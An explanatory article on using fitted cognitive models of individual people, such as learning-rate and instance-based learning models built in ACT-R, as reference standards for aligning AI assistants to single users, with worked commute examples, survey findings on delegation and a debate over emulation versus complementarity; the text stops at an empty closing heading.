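# Using computational cognitive models as reference targets for aligning AI to individuals

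## What a cognitive model of a person is and how it could guide an assistant

A cognitive model is a computer program that imitates the steps a person takes to remember, weigh options and choose. Psychologists write such programs to test theories of the mind. If a program makes the same choices as people, including the same mistakes, the theory behind it gains some support. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University and Duke University, has proposed that a model fitted to one person's recorded choices might also serve as the standard for an AI assistant that acts on that person's behalf. A cognitive model used this way is a reference model. The builders try to make the assistant match it, or somebody checks the assistant's behaviour against it.

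Here, an assistant is software that takes requests in ordinary language and carries out tasks for a user, such as answering a question, drafting a reply to a landlord or booking a train. Alignment to an individual means that the assistant acts in line with what that user wants. Much of the research depends on what "wants" means, which is hard to define.

### The average user and the single user

Developers usually align an assistant to the pooled preferences of many people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes how this works. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers pool the comparisons to train one reward model, a program that scores answers. They then tune the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If 60% of those people like direct answers and 40% like answers with caveats,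 the assistant learns to be direct with everybody.

Developers can personalise an assistant without modelling how its users think. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapted answers to a user's ranking of basic values. Across 152 profiles from a national survey, their method did better when it used only the values relevant to each question than when it used the user's demographics or whole value profile. The gains varied with which values a user ranked highest.

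An assistant can also reach a person's decision for reasons that the person rejects. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often (40% of the time) picked the adviser that argued from the participant's priorities but recommended the opposite of the participant's own decision. Participants were more likely to choose no adviser when the adviser would act for them (38% of choices) than when they would consult it (12%). The researchers inferred each participant's "own" decision from a values questionnaire, so some of the opposing recommendations may have been what the participant would have done anyway. Still, matching a person's decisions is different from matching their reasons, and a cognitive model is an attempt to get closer to the reasons.

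### Two ways to model one decision

Nadia travels to work by bus or by train. The bus is usually the better trip, but yesterday it ran 40 minutes late.

A learned preference model is a statistical model that scores options to predict a person's choices, without modelling how the person thinks. For Nadia, it might score each option by a weighted sum of journey time, fare and number of changes, with weights fitted to her past choices. One late bus barely affects the average journey time, so the model predicts almost the same choice today as it did last week.

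A cognitive model has to include what the delay did to Nadia. One of the simplest appears in a tutorial by Wilson and Collins (2019), *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The program keeps a value for each option and, after every experience, moves that value part of the way towards what happened:

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Suppose Nadia valued the bus at 0.6 and the train at 0.5, on a scale from 0 (dreadful) to 1 (perfect), and yesterday's bus trip scored 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bus's value falls to 0.54 and it remains her favourite, but with a rate of 0.5, its value falls to 0.30, well below the train's.

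The statistical model would capture the same effect if the modeller thought to add "late yesterday" as an input, but the learning rule produces the effect without that addition.

The rule may be wrong about Nadia, though. It keeps the bus at 0.30 until she rides it again. In a rival theory, instance-based learning (IBL), people choose by recalling the outcomes of similar past decisions, weighted by how easily each comes to mind. Today, the late trip is the one she recalls most easily. In three weeks it will have faded nearly as much as the older, better trips, so an IBL model predicts that she will gradually return to the bus without any new experience of it. Her travel record for the month could show which theory fits her better.

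Modellers often write IBL models inside a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed general theory of memory, attention and action. The best-known is ACT-R, which John Anderson and Christian Lebiere developed at Carnegie Mellon. In its memory equations, an item is easier to recall the more often and the more recently a person has encountered it, and its IF–THEN rules select actions. Because a model of a particular task in ACT-R uses these existing mechanisms, fewer parts of it can be adjusted to fit the data. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules* (2025) describes how designers of recommender systems have used the memory equations without the rest of ACT-R to capture how recency and frequency affect what a user picks next.

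### From scores to probabilities

People do not always take the option they value most, so both kinds of model need a rule that turns scores into chances. The commonest is the Bradley–Terry model. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 the difference is 0.8, which gives A a 69% chance. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also convert a split in choices into a score difference. The crowd's 60 to 40 split over direct answers corresponds to a difference of about 0.41 in favour of directness. An assistant that only seeks the higher score will choose the direct answer every time.

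The learning model of Nadia multiplies each value by a second number, β, before applying the same formula. β sets how consistently she follows her values. She chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the better option when β is very high. If β is 5, the bus is worth 0.30 and the train is worth 0.50, the multiplied values differ by 1 and she has a 73% chance of taking the train.

The kind of model you have therefore depends on where the scores come from, not on whether it uses a Bradley–Terry formula. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) model kidney-allocation choices and use the formula for the last step. Their psychological assumptions are in the earlier steps, where the model simplifies each fact about a patient before combining them.

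### What fitting means

In Nadia's model, α and β are free parameters, which means the theory specifies what they do but not their values. Fitting the model means searching for the values that make her recorded choices most probable. Suppose she takes the train this morning. With β held at 5, two candidate learning rates compare as follows.

| Learning rate α | Value of the bus after the delay | Probability of the train | Negative log-likelihood of her choice |
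|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The last column measures error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice she made. The sum over all her choices is the negative log-likelihood, which falls as the model gives higher probability to what she did. On this one morning, the higher learning rate does better. A computer repeats the calculation over hundreds of choices and many pairs of α and β, and keeps the pair with the lowest total.

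The logarithm is used partly for convenience. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. For 1,000 coin tosses, that product has 301 zeros after the decimal point, close to the smallest number ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. Taking logarithms turns the product into a manageable sum. It also gives confident mistakes a large penalty, which *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* describes as an advantage. A model that guesses between two options by coin toss gets a penalty of 0.69 per choice, while a model that gave only 1% to what then happened gets 4.6.

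A model's low score on the choices used to fit it is weak evidence that it will predict new ones. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the person made. This model fits perfectly but can't predict anything. Modellers can address this by testing on held-out data, which are choices, people or tasks they didn't use for fitting. Some of these tests are much harder than others. For a model of Nadia's commute, predicting next Tuesday's trip is an easier test than predicting how she will choose a dentist.

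### Three things a reference model might deliver

Even if the model fits, it is unclear what an assistant should take from it. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish between forward and inverse models. A forward model uses a person's goals and beliefs to predict what they will do, which gives a predicted choice. An inverse model uses what the person did to infer the goals and beliefs behind it, which gives an inferred preference, or what the person values once the model has allowed for errors and limits. Neither is the same as an endorsed choice, which is what the person would stand by after getting the relevant information and having time to reflect.

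All three can differ in a simple choice of lunch. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker, Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. From a distance she values the café more, but at the shop door she values the nearby donut more. The predicted choice on that route is therefore the donut, but the inferred preference is the café, because otherwise she would have had no reason to walk towards it. When such a walker ended up with donuts on two days out of three, the paper's model still put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, while a model with no allowance for temptation concluded that she preferred donuts.

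We can extend the original example. Someone shows Alice how much she spends on bought lunches in a year, and after thinking about it over a weekend, she decides to bring soup from home and save for a trip. That is her endorsed choice, but her record contains only restaurants, so no analysis of the record alone could have produced it.

These readings overlap with an older list of goals for an AI that serves one person, set out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020): follow the person's instructions, follow their intentions, satisfy the preferences their behaviour reveals, satisfy the preferences they would have if rational and informed, or serve their objective interests. Data on revealed preferences exist, but Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, and that people with few opportunities learn to want little. Using informed preferences removes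 some of these errors, but it requires a standard for correcting behaviour that the behaviour itself does not provide. Reference models face the same problem. A predicted choice can be tested against the person's next choice, but an inferred preference depends on which deviations the modeller counts as mistakes, and an endorsed choice needs evidence from outside the choice record, most obviously from asking the person.

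The gap has practical consequences. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one recommender on what people said they wanted to read and another on what they said they would ideally want to read. Among the 2,504 participants for whom the two recommendations differed, 52% opted for the article aimed at actual preferences and 40% for the one aimed at ideal preferences. After reading, the ideal-preference group felt better off, by 3.91 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale. A quick rating of what one would ideally read falls well short of informed reflection, so this is at best indirect evidence about endorsed choices. Both recommenders were learned preference models, so aiming at ideal preferences does not in itself require a cognitive model.

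### Specifying and checking

A reference model can be used before or after an assistant acts. In the first use, specifying, the model determines what the assistant should do. For example, the assistant might book the option that the reference model of Nadia ranks highest, or its developers might train it on choices that the model generates. Either way, the assistant will repeat any error in the model.

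In the second use, checking, the developers build the assistant however they like, and an auditor compares its actions with the reference model's output. An error in the reference now causes a false alarm or a missed fault, which is usually less serious than a wrong booking. Checking is difficult because a person's choices vary from day to day. If the model gives the bus a 27% chance on mornings like this one, a single bus booking is no cause for concern, but seven bus bookings on ten such mornings are. If Nadia's choices were independent from day to day, she would take the bus at least seven times in only about one of every 180 sets of ten mornings.

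If developers use the same cognitive model to train an assistant and to audit it, the audit will not catch the model's faults. The assistant will learn those faults in training and still pass, because the audit checks whether it agrees with the model.

Some systems use cognitive models for neither purpose. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that watches simulated users navigate to a goal, infers how fast each one forgets, and times its hints accordingly. The assistant mostly left users with good memories alone and gave more forgetful users far more help. Here the model describes a weakness that the assistant should make up for rather than match. Cognitive tutors, teaching programs that grew out of ACT-R in the 1980s, work in a related way, following a pupil's steps through a problem to choose feedback.

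### From the cognitive twin to cognitive alignment

Around 2020, *Cognitive Twin*, by Somers, Oltramari and Lebiere, gave concrete form to the idea of an assistant that decides as its owner would. It described an ACT-R assistant that picks party guests from past ratings, and tested it on simulated people. The tools for going further were lacking. Ho and Griffiths wrote in 2021 that engineers would come to them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into their systems, and that they had to disappoint them because none existed.

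In 2025 Cleotilde Gonzalez and Hoda Heidari proposed that people and machines need "cognitive AI", systems that emulate human cognitive processes, to work well together when conditions keep changing. In *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, Gonzalez and Malloy (2026) proposed also using cognitive AI to guide and train large data-driven systems through human-like data, which is close to the specifying use. In *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argued for AI that reasons as its user would with enough time and information.

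*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, a reply to Gonzalez and Heidari, argues that AI trained on behavioural data already learns human-like regularities without any explicit theory, so the distinction between cognitive and ordinary AI matters little in practice. This claim is partly empirical and can be tested by comparing their predictions on held-out data.

None of these works describes a publicly available general assistant whose developers use fitted cognitive models to align it to individual users. Keswani and colleagues write that machine learning still lacks robust methods for building AI of this kind.

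## Deciding what the model should stand for

Before fitting a model of a person, a designer has to decide what the assistant will use it for. On the morning after Nadia's bus ran 40 minutes late, her model with the higher learning rate predicts a 73% chance that she takes the train, so an assistant that does what she would do books the train. An assistant that serves what she values might book the bus, because the bus is usually the better trip and one bad day is weak evidence against it. A third assistant might check the live timetable and tell her that a signal fault has closed the railway line. She doesn't know this, and no model of her choices or values would include it.

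On most mornings all three assistants would do the same thing. When they differ, which one is right depends on the job Nadia has given the assistant.

### Delegate, adviser and safety check

A delegate acts while the person is elsewhere. For small matters of taste, such as whether Nadia would order the lentil soup, the predicted choice is probably the right standard. But people also have habits they would not want a delegate to copy. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour degrees from elite universities. A delegate fitted to her choices would apply that preference to every applicant. A delegate that aims at her endorsed choice would serve her better. Her past choices don't directly show what she would endorse, so the delegate has to start from the predicted choice and check with her when it conflicts with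 what she says. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision.

An adviser leaves the decision with the person, so repeating the predicted choice adds nothing. The adviser needs the inferred preference to pick a recommendation. The predicted choice still helps the adviser decide when to speak. If Nadia is about to take the bus and the bus serves her values best, the adviser can keep quiet. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of how people use this advice, describes evidence that decision-makers rely on AI advice more when it complements their own expertise, although they do not always trust the adviser more.

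A safety check stops or queries an action before it takes effect. The predicted choice is a good standard for checking the assistant's actions. If Nadia's model gives her a 1% chance of choosing a booking, the check should query it, even if it later turns out to be a good booking. But the predicted choice can't be the standard for Nadia's own actions, because an accurate model will predict that she sometimes buys a ticket for the wrong date. The check has to compare her action with her inferred preference, or with a rule she agreed to in advance.

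Predicting a person's mistake can still be useful as a warning. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, fitted models to individual players in a search-and-rescue game built in Minecraft. The models produced estimates, including a player's mental workload and chance of error, that other software could use to decide whether to intervene. Preventing predicted errors requires a way to distinguish them from choices that reflect the person's values, which is a hard formal problem.

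### Do people want a delegate that reasons as they do?

An assistant could match all of Nadia's decisions but reach them by reasoning she would find bizarre. Keswani and colleagues think that many people would object to this, especially when the stakes are high. People who hand over a serious decision want to know where the AI is likely to fail, so they need to understand its explanations. Reasoning that resembles their own should be easier to follow, because judging an unfamiliar line of thought requires them to set their own aside. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning is easier to follow. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2024 melanoma diagnosis study by Chanda and colleagues, which found that dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. Keswani and colleagues also give a moral reason for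 objecting, which is that some people want an AI acting for them to do the right thing for what they regard as the right reasons.

To find out what people want, they surveyed 150 people in the United States, excluding eight for unusually short or long completion times. Participants read about three kinds of AI. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its answers. The second could, but its reasoning might feel foreign. The third could also explain itself accurately, and its designers meant it to mirror "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

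Asked to suppose that all three were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI. A single scenario was enough for a yes, so participants' choices across 16 specific uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority chose the human-reasoning AI for 5 of these uses, including advice on a moral dilemma, decisions about bail, the allocation of scarce medical treatment and military targeting. Participants leaned towards the AI with foreign reasoning for troubleshooting software, comparing investment risks and flagging card fraud.

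However, a "thoughtful, informed person" need not be the participant, so these answers support human-like reasoning in general but are only weak evidence for modeling one individual. A ranking task in the same survey is more relevant to individual models. Participants ranked six systems for two kinds of life-or-death decision: whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident, and who should receive a donated kidney. All six were supposed to be equally good at matching the decisions the participant would make with enough time and information. An AI that reasoned as the participant would want to, was easy to understand and could be modified ranked first. The same AI without the option to modify it ranked second, ahead of one that was easy to understand and modifiable but reasoned differently. On the whole, participants preferred to give up the ability to modify the system rather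 than reasoning like their own.

They also wanted the AI to correct them. Participants rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. The rating for making the same decisions as the participant was 0.37 higher when the stakes were high, the smallest rise of the five. The rating for correcting the participant's systematic errors was 0.76 higher. The two wishes are compatible if people want an AI to make their endorsed choices, meaning the ones they would make on a good day.

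The survey asked about imaginary systems that were equally accurate, so nobody had to choose between an AI that reasons like its user and one that is right more often. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust should rest mainly on objective performance. Keswani and colleagues, most of whose participants rated accuracy essential, agree that it is among the most important criteria. They claim only that some people, in some settings, will also want similar reasoning. How much accuracy those people would give up for it remains unknown.

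It is also unclear what "reasoning like me" refers to. A model in ACT-R describes how quickly memories fade, which people aren't aware of as it happens. Interviews with clinicians suggest that users look instead at whether the AI weighs the factors they weigh. Keswani and colleagues therefore propose targeting the conscious reasoning people use in a particular kind of decision. A reference model could reproduce Nadia's forgetting perfectly and still seem alien to her because it ignored the number of changes on a journey.

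### What medics will hand over

Military medics have a more concrete reason to think about delegation, because they may have to decide which casualty to treat first when experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one medic who treats several moderately injured patients because that saves the most lives, and another who goes to the most severely injured. The work is part of In the Moment, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA investigates whether people delegate more readily to an AI aligned with them individually.

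Keswani and colleagues summarise two results on this question. In *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, Summerville, de Visser and colleagues (2025) found that triage experts and members of the public were both more likely to trust an AI, and to delegate to it, if they perceived it as making medical decisions the way they would. Perceived similarity is somewhat hard to interpret, because a medic who already trusts a system may be quicker to think it decides as he does.

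The other result shows that some differences matter much more than others. Borders, Leung and Condon (2025) asked medics about delegating to other medics. The medics were willing to delegate to a colleague who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, provided the colleague stayed within an acceptable professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own triage were often unwilling to delegate to someone who put members of their own group first. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people might extend the same tolerance to machines, which is plausible but untested.

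A single score for how closely a model matches a medic will mislead if the medic objects to some kinds of error more than others. A model that is slightly too cautious in fifty decisions could easily have a worse negative log-likelihood than one that favours the medic's own unit in two, yet the medic might accept the first and refuse the second. The designer has to specify separately which departures are acceptable, by allowing a range for risk tolerance and ruling out group favouritism altogether. The outright prohibitions fit well in the safety check, because there they apply even when the medic's own record contains a lapse.

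### Copying the person or making up for the person

Medics' willingness to delegate does not show whether the patients do better. Gonzalez and Heidari's 2025 argument for cognitive AI is about performance. According to their critic's summary, they consider cognitive AI essential for complementarity, meaning that people and AI together do better than either would alone.

In *Cognitive AI*, Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues describe a progression from AI adviser to teammate. An ordinary AI adviser makes recommendations and leaves the person to interpret them while keeping track of both the task and the AI's limitations. If the system also models the person's memory and reasoning, it can adapt its advice, and how it presents the options, to that person's state of mind. Eventually it could work as a teammate that makes some of the decisions. In one application, the researchers use IBL to simulate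 how people enrolled in a public health programme forget and shift their attention. They hope to predict continued engagement more accurately than a standard neural network does, so that the programme's limited help goes to those most likely to benefit.

*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* disputes two premises of this argument.

The first is that cognitive AI differs in practice from AI trained on behavioural data. The reply could well be right that the two do not differ if the reference is a person's predicted choices. Other readings of the reference require more than prediction. To advise Nadia well, an assistant must distinguish "she avoids the bus because she dislikes it" from "she avoids the bus because yesterday is fresh in her mind", and a system can predict her next trip without doing so. A cognitive model makes this distinction explicitly, though it may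 get it wrong.

The second disputed premise is that an AI must mirror human cognition, including its limitations, to complement it. According to the reply, if noise and bias are basic features of human thinking, a good partner should compensate for them. Korteling and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021, recommending systems that fill the gaps in human cognition. The objection is strong against a delegate that copies its user's lapses, but much weaker against an adviser that contains a model of them. For example, the assistant that timed its hints to each user's forgetting did not have to forget anything itself. The middle stage described by Cai and colleagues is an adviser of this kind, so the two sides are closer on this point than the reply's title suggests.

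The reply recommends four things instead of emulation: allocating roles sensibly, communicating uncertainty, personalising in ways that improve decisions, and having people and AI model the features of each other that matter for the task. It would judge the result by the team's outcomes, not by fidelity to a theory of the mind. That test is reasonable when everyone agrees on what a good outcome is, as in finding survivors. But when medics disagree about whom to save first, they are disagreeing about which outcome measure to use.

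Gonzalez and Heidari do not appear to have published a direct rejoinder, but their later work emphasises division of labour more. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, including Heidari, 2026) offers a framework for distributing reasoning, memory and attention across people and AI. Carnegie Mellon's account of it, *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, lists dividing up roles among the design principles, much as the reply recommends. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* calls for AI that "complements and extends human cognition" and combines cognitive models with large data-driven systems, for example by having the data-driven system translate a user's goals into a form the cognitive model can use. In a July 2026 talk, *Designing Complementary Intelligence*, Gonzalez still presented cognitive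 models as the foundation for systems that enhance human decisions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an explicit theory of the mind is worth the effort of building.

### What agreement costs

An adviser that only corrects people may find that they stop listening. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turned this worry into a theorem. In their model, the person always makes the final decision. When she is confident, she follows her own judgement. When she is unsure, she sometimes takes the assistant's advice, and how often depends on how much it agreed with her in the cases where she was confident. If it contradicted her in a share q of those cases, she follows it with probability 1 − q. Her error rate in the unsure cases is then

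(1 − q) × assistant's error rate + q × her own error rate

Suppose that on her own she gets 40% of the unsure cases wrong. An assistant that errs in 10% of them but contradicts her in half of the confident cases leaves her with an error rate of 25% on the unsure cases. One that errs in 20% but contradicts her in 5% of the confident cases leaves her with 21%. The second assistant is less accurate but helps her more, because she follows its advice more often.

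A designer would like an assistant that agrees with her when she is confident and is right when she is not. The theorem concerns a single model that must do both with one set of parameters. It sets a minimum on the price of agreement, meaning how much the model's error in the unsure cases grows for each small reduction in its disagreement in the confident ones:

price ≥ (λ / κ) × (d_c / d_a) × (−cos φ)

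Here d_a is the distance from the model's current parameters to those that agree best with the person, and d_c is the distance to those that do best in the unsure cases. λ compares how sharply the two kinds of error change as the parameters move. The angle φ shows whether the two goals conflict. If they do, cos φ is negative and the lower bound is positive; otherwise the formula gives no useful lower bound. κ = 2α − 1, where α is the person's accuracy when she is confident. If her accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, κ drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and the lower bound quadruples, other things being equal.

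As the model approaches the best possible agreement, d_a shrinks towards zero, so each further adjustment gains almost no agreement while doing about as much damage elsewhere as before. The damage per unit of agreement gained therefore grows without limit. A moderate increase in agreement may still do little damage.

The proof assumes a standard form of training error (logistic loss with a penalty on large parameters). The term κ comes from an analysis of yes-or-no decisions that treats the person's and the model's errors as conditionally independent. The bigger assumptions are that the person never changes her mind when confident, and that she trusts the model less every time it contradicts her, even if it later proves correct.

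The proposed remedy is to train two models and use the answer of whichever is more confident. One model learns to imitate the person where she is confident, and the other learns to answer correctly where she is unsure. Amin and colleagues tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone got 65.1% right.

| Assistant | Its accuracy alone | Accuracy of person with assistant |
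|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy on all cases | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to imitate confident judgements | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained for accuracy in unsure cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, choosing the more confident | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People did worse with the imitator than on their own, because they came to trust it on the objects and it then gave them bad advice about the dogs. People did best when teamed with the pair of models, but the pair alone scored 7.5 points higher than that team and was the most accurate arrangement on this task.

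Amin and colleagues simulated all the people in these team decisions, using data from a pilot study with 4,644 annotations. The simulated people took advice exactly as the theory assumes, so the experiment shows how large the gain would be if real people behaved that way, but not whether they do.

Dog breeds also have right answers that do not depend on who is looking, but many of the questions a personal assistant handles have no such answer. If Nadia prefers the bus, the assistant has no independent fact to weigh against agreeing with her. The trade-off applies to the factual parts of her decision, such as whether the trains are running. A designer could match her on what she cares about and correct her on the facts, but Amin and colleagues instead propose dividing cases by confidence. Their imitating model would agree with a medic who was certain but wrong about how fast a patient was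 bleeding, though in their account he would have ignored the correction anyway. A safety check that could delay his decision would not depend on him taking advice.

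## Modelling how a person learns from experience

Delegates, advisers and safety checks all need a model that predicts what the person will do next. Instance-based learning gives a detailed method for building one for repeated choices whose results people see, such as which route to take or which shop to use. The builder needs a record of what the person chose and how it turned out, plus three equations for memory. The method leaves several decisions to the builder's judgement, and these can change the prediction completely.

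Ana cycles to work and knows two shortcuts. Route A always saves her 3 minutes over the main road. Route B saved her 4 minutes on day 1, 4 minutes on day 2 and nothing on day 4. On day 3 she took route A. The model has to predict which route she will take on day 5.

### What the model stores

An IBL model stores each experience as an instance, which records a situation, an action and an outcome. One of Ana's would be "weekday morning, route B, saved 4 minutes". In the process described in *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* (Gonzalez, 2023), the model retrieves instances that resemble the present situation, combines their outcomes into an expected value for each option, and selects the option with the highest value. It then observes the result and updates its memory. If nothing in memory resembles the situation, the model uses a rule of thumb, or instances that the modeller added at the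 start to represent the person's expectations.

Repeated identical experiences are stored as one instance with several dates. Ana's model therefore has one instance for route A and two for route B: "saved 4 minutes" (days 1 and 2) and "saved nothing" (day 4). *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) presents this version of the theory and a software library that runs it.

### The equations

Activation measures how readily an instance comes to mind:

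activation = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + …) + M × S + noise

Each t is the time since one occurrence of the experience, and d is the decay rate. With the usual decay of 0.5, an experience from four days ago adds half as much to the sum as one from yesterday, and one from a hundred days ago adds a tenth as much. So recent experiences count for more, as do frequent ones, because each occurrence adds a term.

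S is the similarity between the stored situation and the present one, and is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise. The mismatch penalty, M, sets how much a difference in situation matters. The model draws new random noise for each instance at each decision, and the parameter σ sets the noise's typical size.

The recency and frequency term comes from ACT-R. *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, by Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, traces it to a 1991 study by Anderson and Schooler of how past encounters with a piece of information predict when someone will need it again. The term follows the logarithm of the odds that the person will need the information. On this view, forgetting is reasonable because old information is less likely to be useful.

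The next equation turns activations into recall probabilities:

probability of recalling i = exp(activation of i / τ) / sum of exp(activation / τ) over all instances of the same option

The parameter τ is called the temperature. At a high temperature all the instances are about equally likely to come to mind, while at a low one the most active instance is by far the most likely. Nguyen and colleagues set τ to σ × √2, so σ controls both the random draws and the temperature.

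Finally, the model multiplies each outcome by its recall probability and adds up the results:

blended value = P₁x₁ + P₂x₂ + …

This is an ordinary expected value, except that the probabilities depend on how easily the outcomes come to mind.

### Ana's fifth morning

This example uses a decay of 0.5 and a noise parameter of 0.25, which gives a temperature of 0.25 × 1.414 = 0.354. For now, it omits the random draw and treats all the mornings as alike, so S is 0. Route B's two instances work out as follows.

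| Memory of route B | Days ago | Sum of (days ago)^−0.5 | Activation (log of the sum) | exp(activation / 0.354) | Recall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved 4 minutes | 4 and 3 | 0.500 + 0.577 = 1.077 | 0.075 | 1.235 | 1.235 / 2.235 = 0.552 |
| Saved nothing | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 / 2.235 = 0.448 |

Route B's blended value is 0.552 × 4 + 0.448 × 0 = 2.21 minutes. Route A has only had one outcome, so its value is 3 minutes whatever that outcome's activation. The model predicts that Ana will choose route A, though she might also choose it for reasons unrelated to memory, such as a dislike of uncertainty.

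A plain average would also favour route A, because route B has saved an average of 2.67 minutes a trip. If A saved only 2.5 minutes, the average would favour B, but the IBL model would still predict A because yesterday's wasted trip has so much weight.

That weight shrinks quickly. If Ana takes A on days 5 and 6, the value of B rises to 2.78 on day 6 and 3.01 on day 7, when the model predicts that she will go back to B. In the long run, B's value approaches 3.51 as the chance of recalling the bad trip falls to 12%, although one trip in three was bad. This happens because the low temperature makes an outcome that has occurred twice about seven times as likely to come to mind as one that has occurred once, when both are old. People show a similar pattern. According to Gonzalez, a key finding of research on decisions from experience is that people act as if rare events were rarer than they are.

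Putting the random draws back turns the prediction into a probability. On day 5, the draws lift B's value above 3 about 30% of the time, so the model predicts a 70% chance that Ana takes A. For more complicated choices, modellers can run the model many times and count how often it picks each option. They need these probabilities to calculate the negative log-likelihood.

Ana's problem is close to a standard laboratory gamble in which one option always pays 3 and the other pays 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Nguyen and colleagues simulated 1,000 players, each playing 100 rounds of this gamble. The players chose the risky option, which pays more on average, in about 83% of rounds.

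### Which numbers to fix and which to fit

| Parameter | What it controls | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Decay (d) | How fast experiences fade | Fixed at 0.5 |
| Noise (σ) | How much activation varies from moment to moment | Fixed, often at 0.25 |
| Temperature (τ) | How strongly recall favours the most active instance | Tied to the noise, or fixed at 1 |
| Mismatch penalty (M) | How much a difference in situation matters | Fixed at a default, or fitted |
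| Retrieval threshold | The activation below which an instance cannot come to mind | Left out, fixed or fitted |
| Starting instances | What the person expects before any experience | Chosen by the modeller |

A decay of 0.5 has become the default because, as Taatgen and colleagues report, it has worked across a large range of applications. Fixing the decay prevents the model from being adjusted to fit a few odd choices, but it also assumes that Ana forgets at a typical rate. The prediction depends on that assumption. B's value on day 5 is 0.72 with a decay of 1 and 3.51 with no decay. The model predicts B only if the decay is below about 0.25, so a single morning's choice is evidence only of whether Ana's decay is likely to be above or below that value.

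Starting instances matter most when the record is short. For the laboratory gamble, Nguyen and colleagues gave each option an imaginary past outcome of 4.4, higher than anything it could actually pay, so that the simulated players would try both. Adding the same instance, dated the day before Ana's record begins, to each of her routes changes A's value to 3.30 and B's to 2.31, but the prediction is still A.

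Modellers can also represent a person's memory capacity with one fitted number. Taatgen and colleagues describe a test in which people read out strings of letters and digits and then tried to recall the digits. The researchers varied only W, an ACT-R parameter for how much the current goal activates related memories. With W set to 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1, the model reproduced the scores of three quite different participants, including how each one's recall fell as the lists got longer. Taatgen and colleagues add that people may also differ in their strategies, and that working out an individual's knowledge and strategies is arduous.

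### Model tracing

An IBL model can be personal even if every parameter is at its default, because its memory can hold one person's experiences. Model tracing is the technique for keeping that memory accurate. It grew out of cognitive tutors. Lebiere and colleagues describe the procedure for each decision:

1. The model predicts a choice from its current memory.
2. The modeller compares the prediction with what the person did.
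3. The software makes the model take the person's action instead of its own.
4. The model stores that action with the outcome the person got, and moves on to the next decision.

Suppose the model predicts route A on day 5, but Ana takes route B and saves 4 minutes. Tracing adds day 5 to the "saved 4 minutes" instance. On day 6 the value of B is 3.78 and the model predicts B. Without tracing, the model would have recorded its own predicted choice, route A, for day 5. Its value for B on day 6 would be 2.78, and it would predict A again. After a few weeks of this, its memories would no longer match Ana's experience.

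Tracing requires a record of the outcomes of a person's choices as well as the choices themselves. A travel app might record which way Ana went and how long it took, but not that a driver nearly hit her. It would also miss what she learned without travelling, such as from a colleague's remark that route B was clear on day 3. The model that Lebiere and colleagues traced stores nothing about the option a person did not take. They point out that this can produce biases such as risk aversion, because a bad experience with an option discourages the person from trying it again, which might have corrected the bad impression. Many people behave that way, but a person who keeps hearing about the other route may not.

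### The cognitive twin

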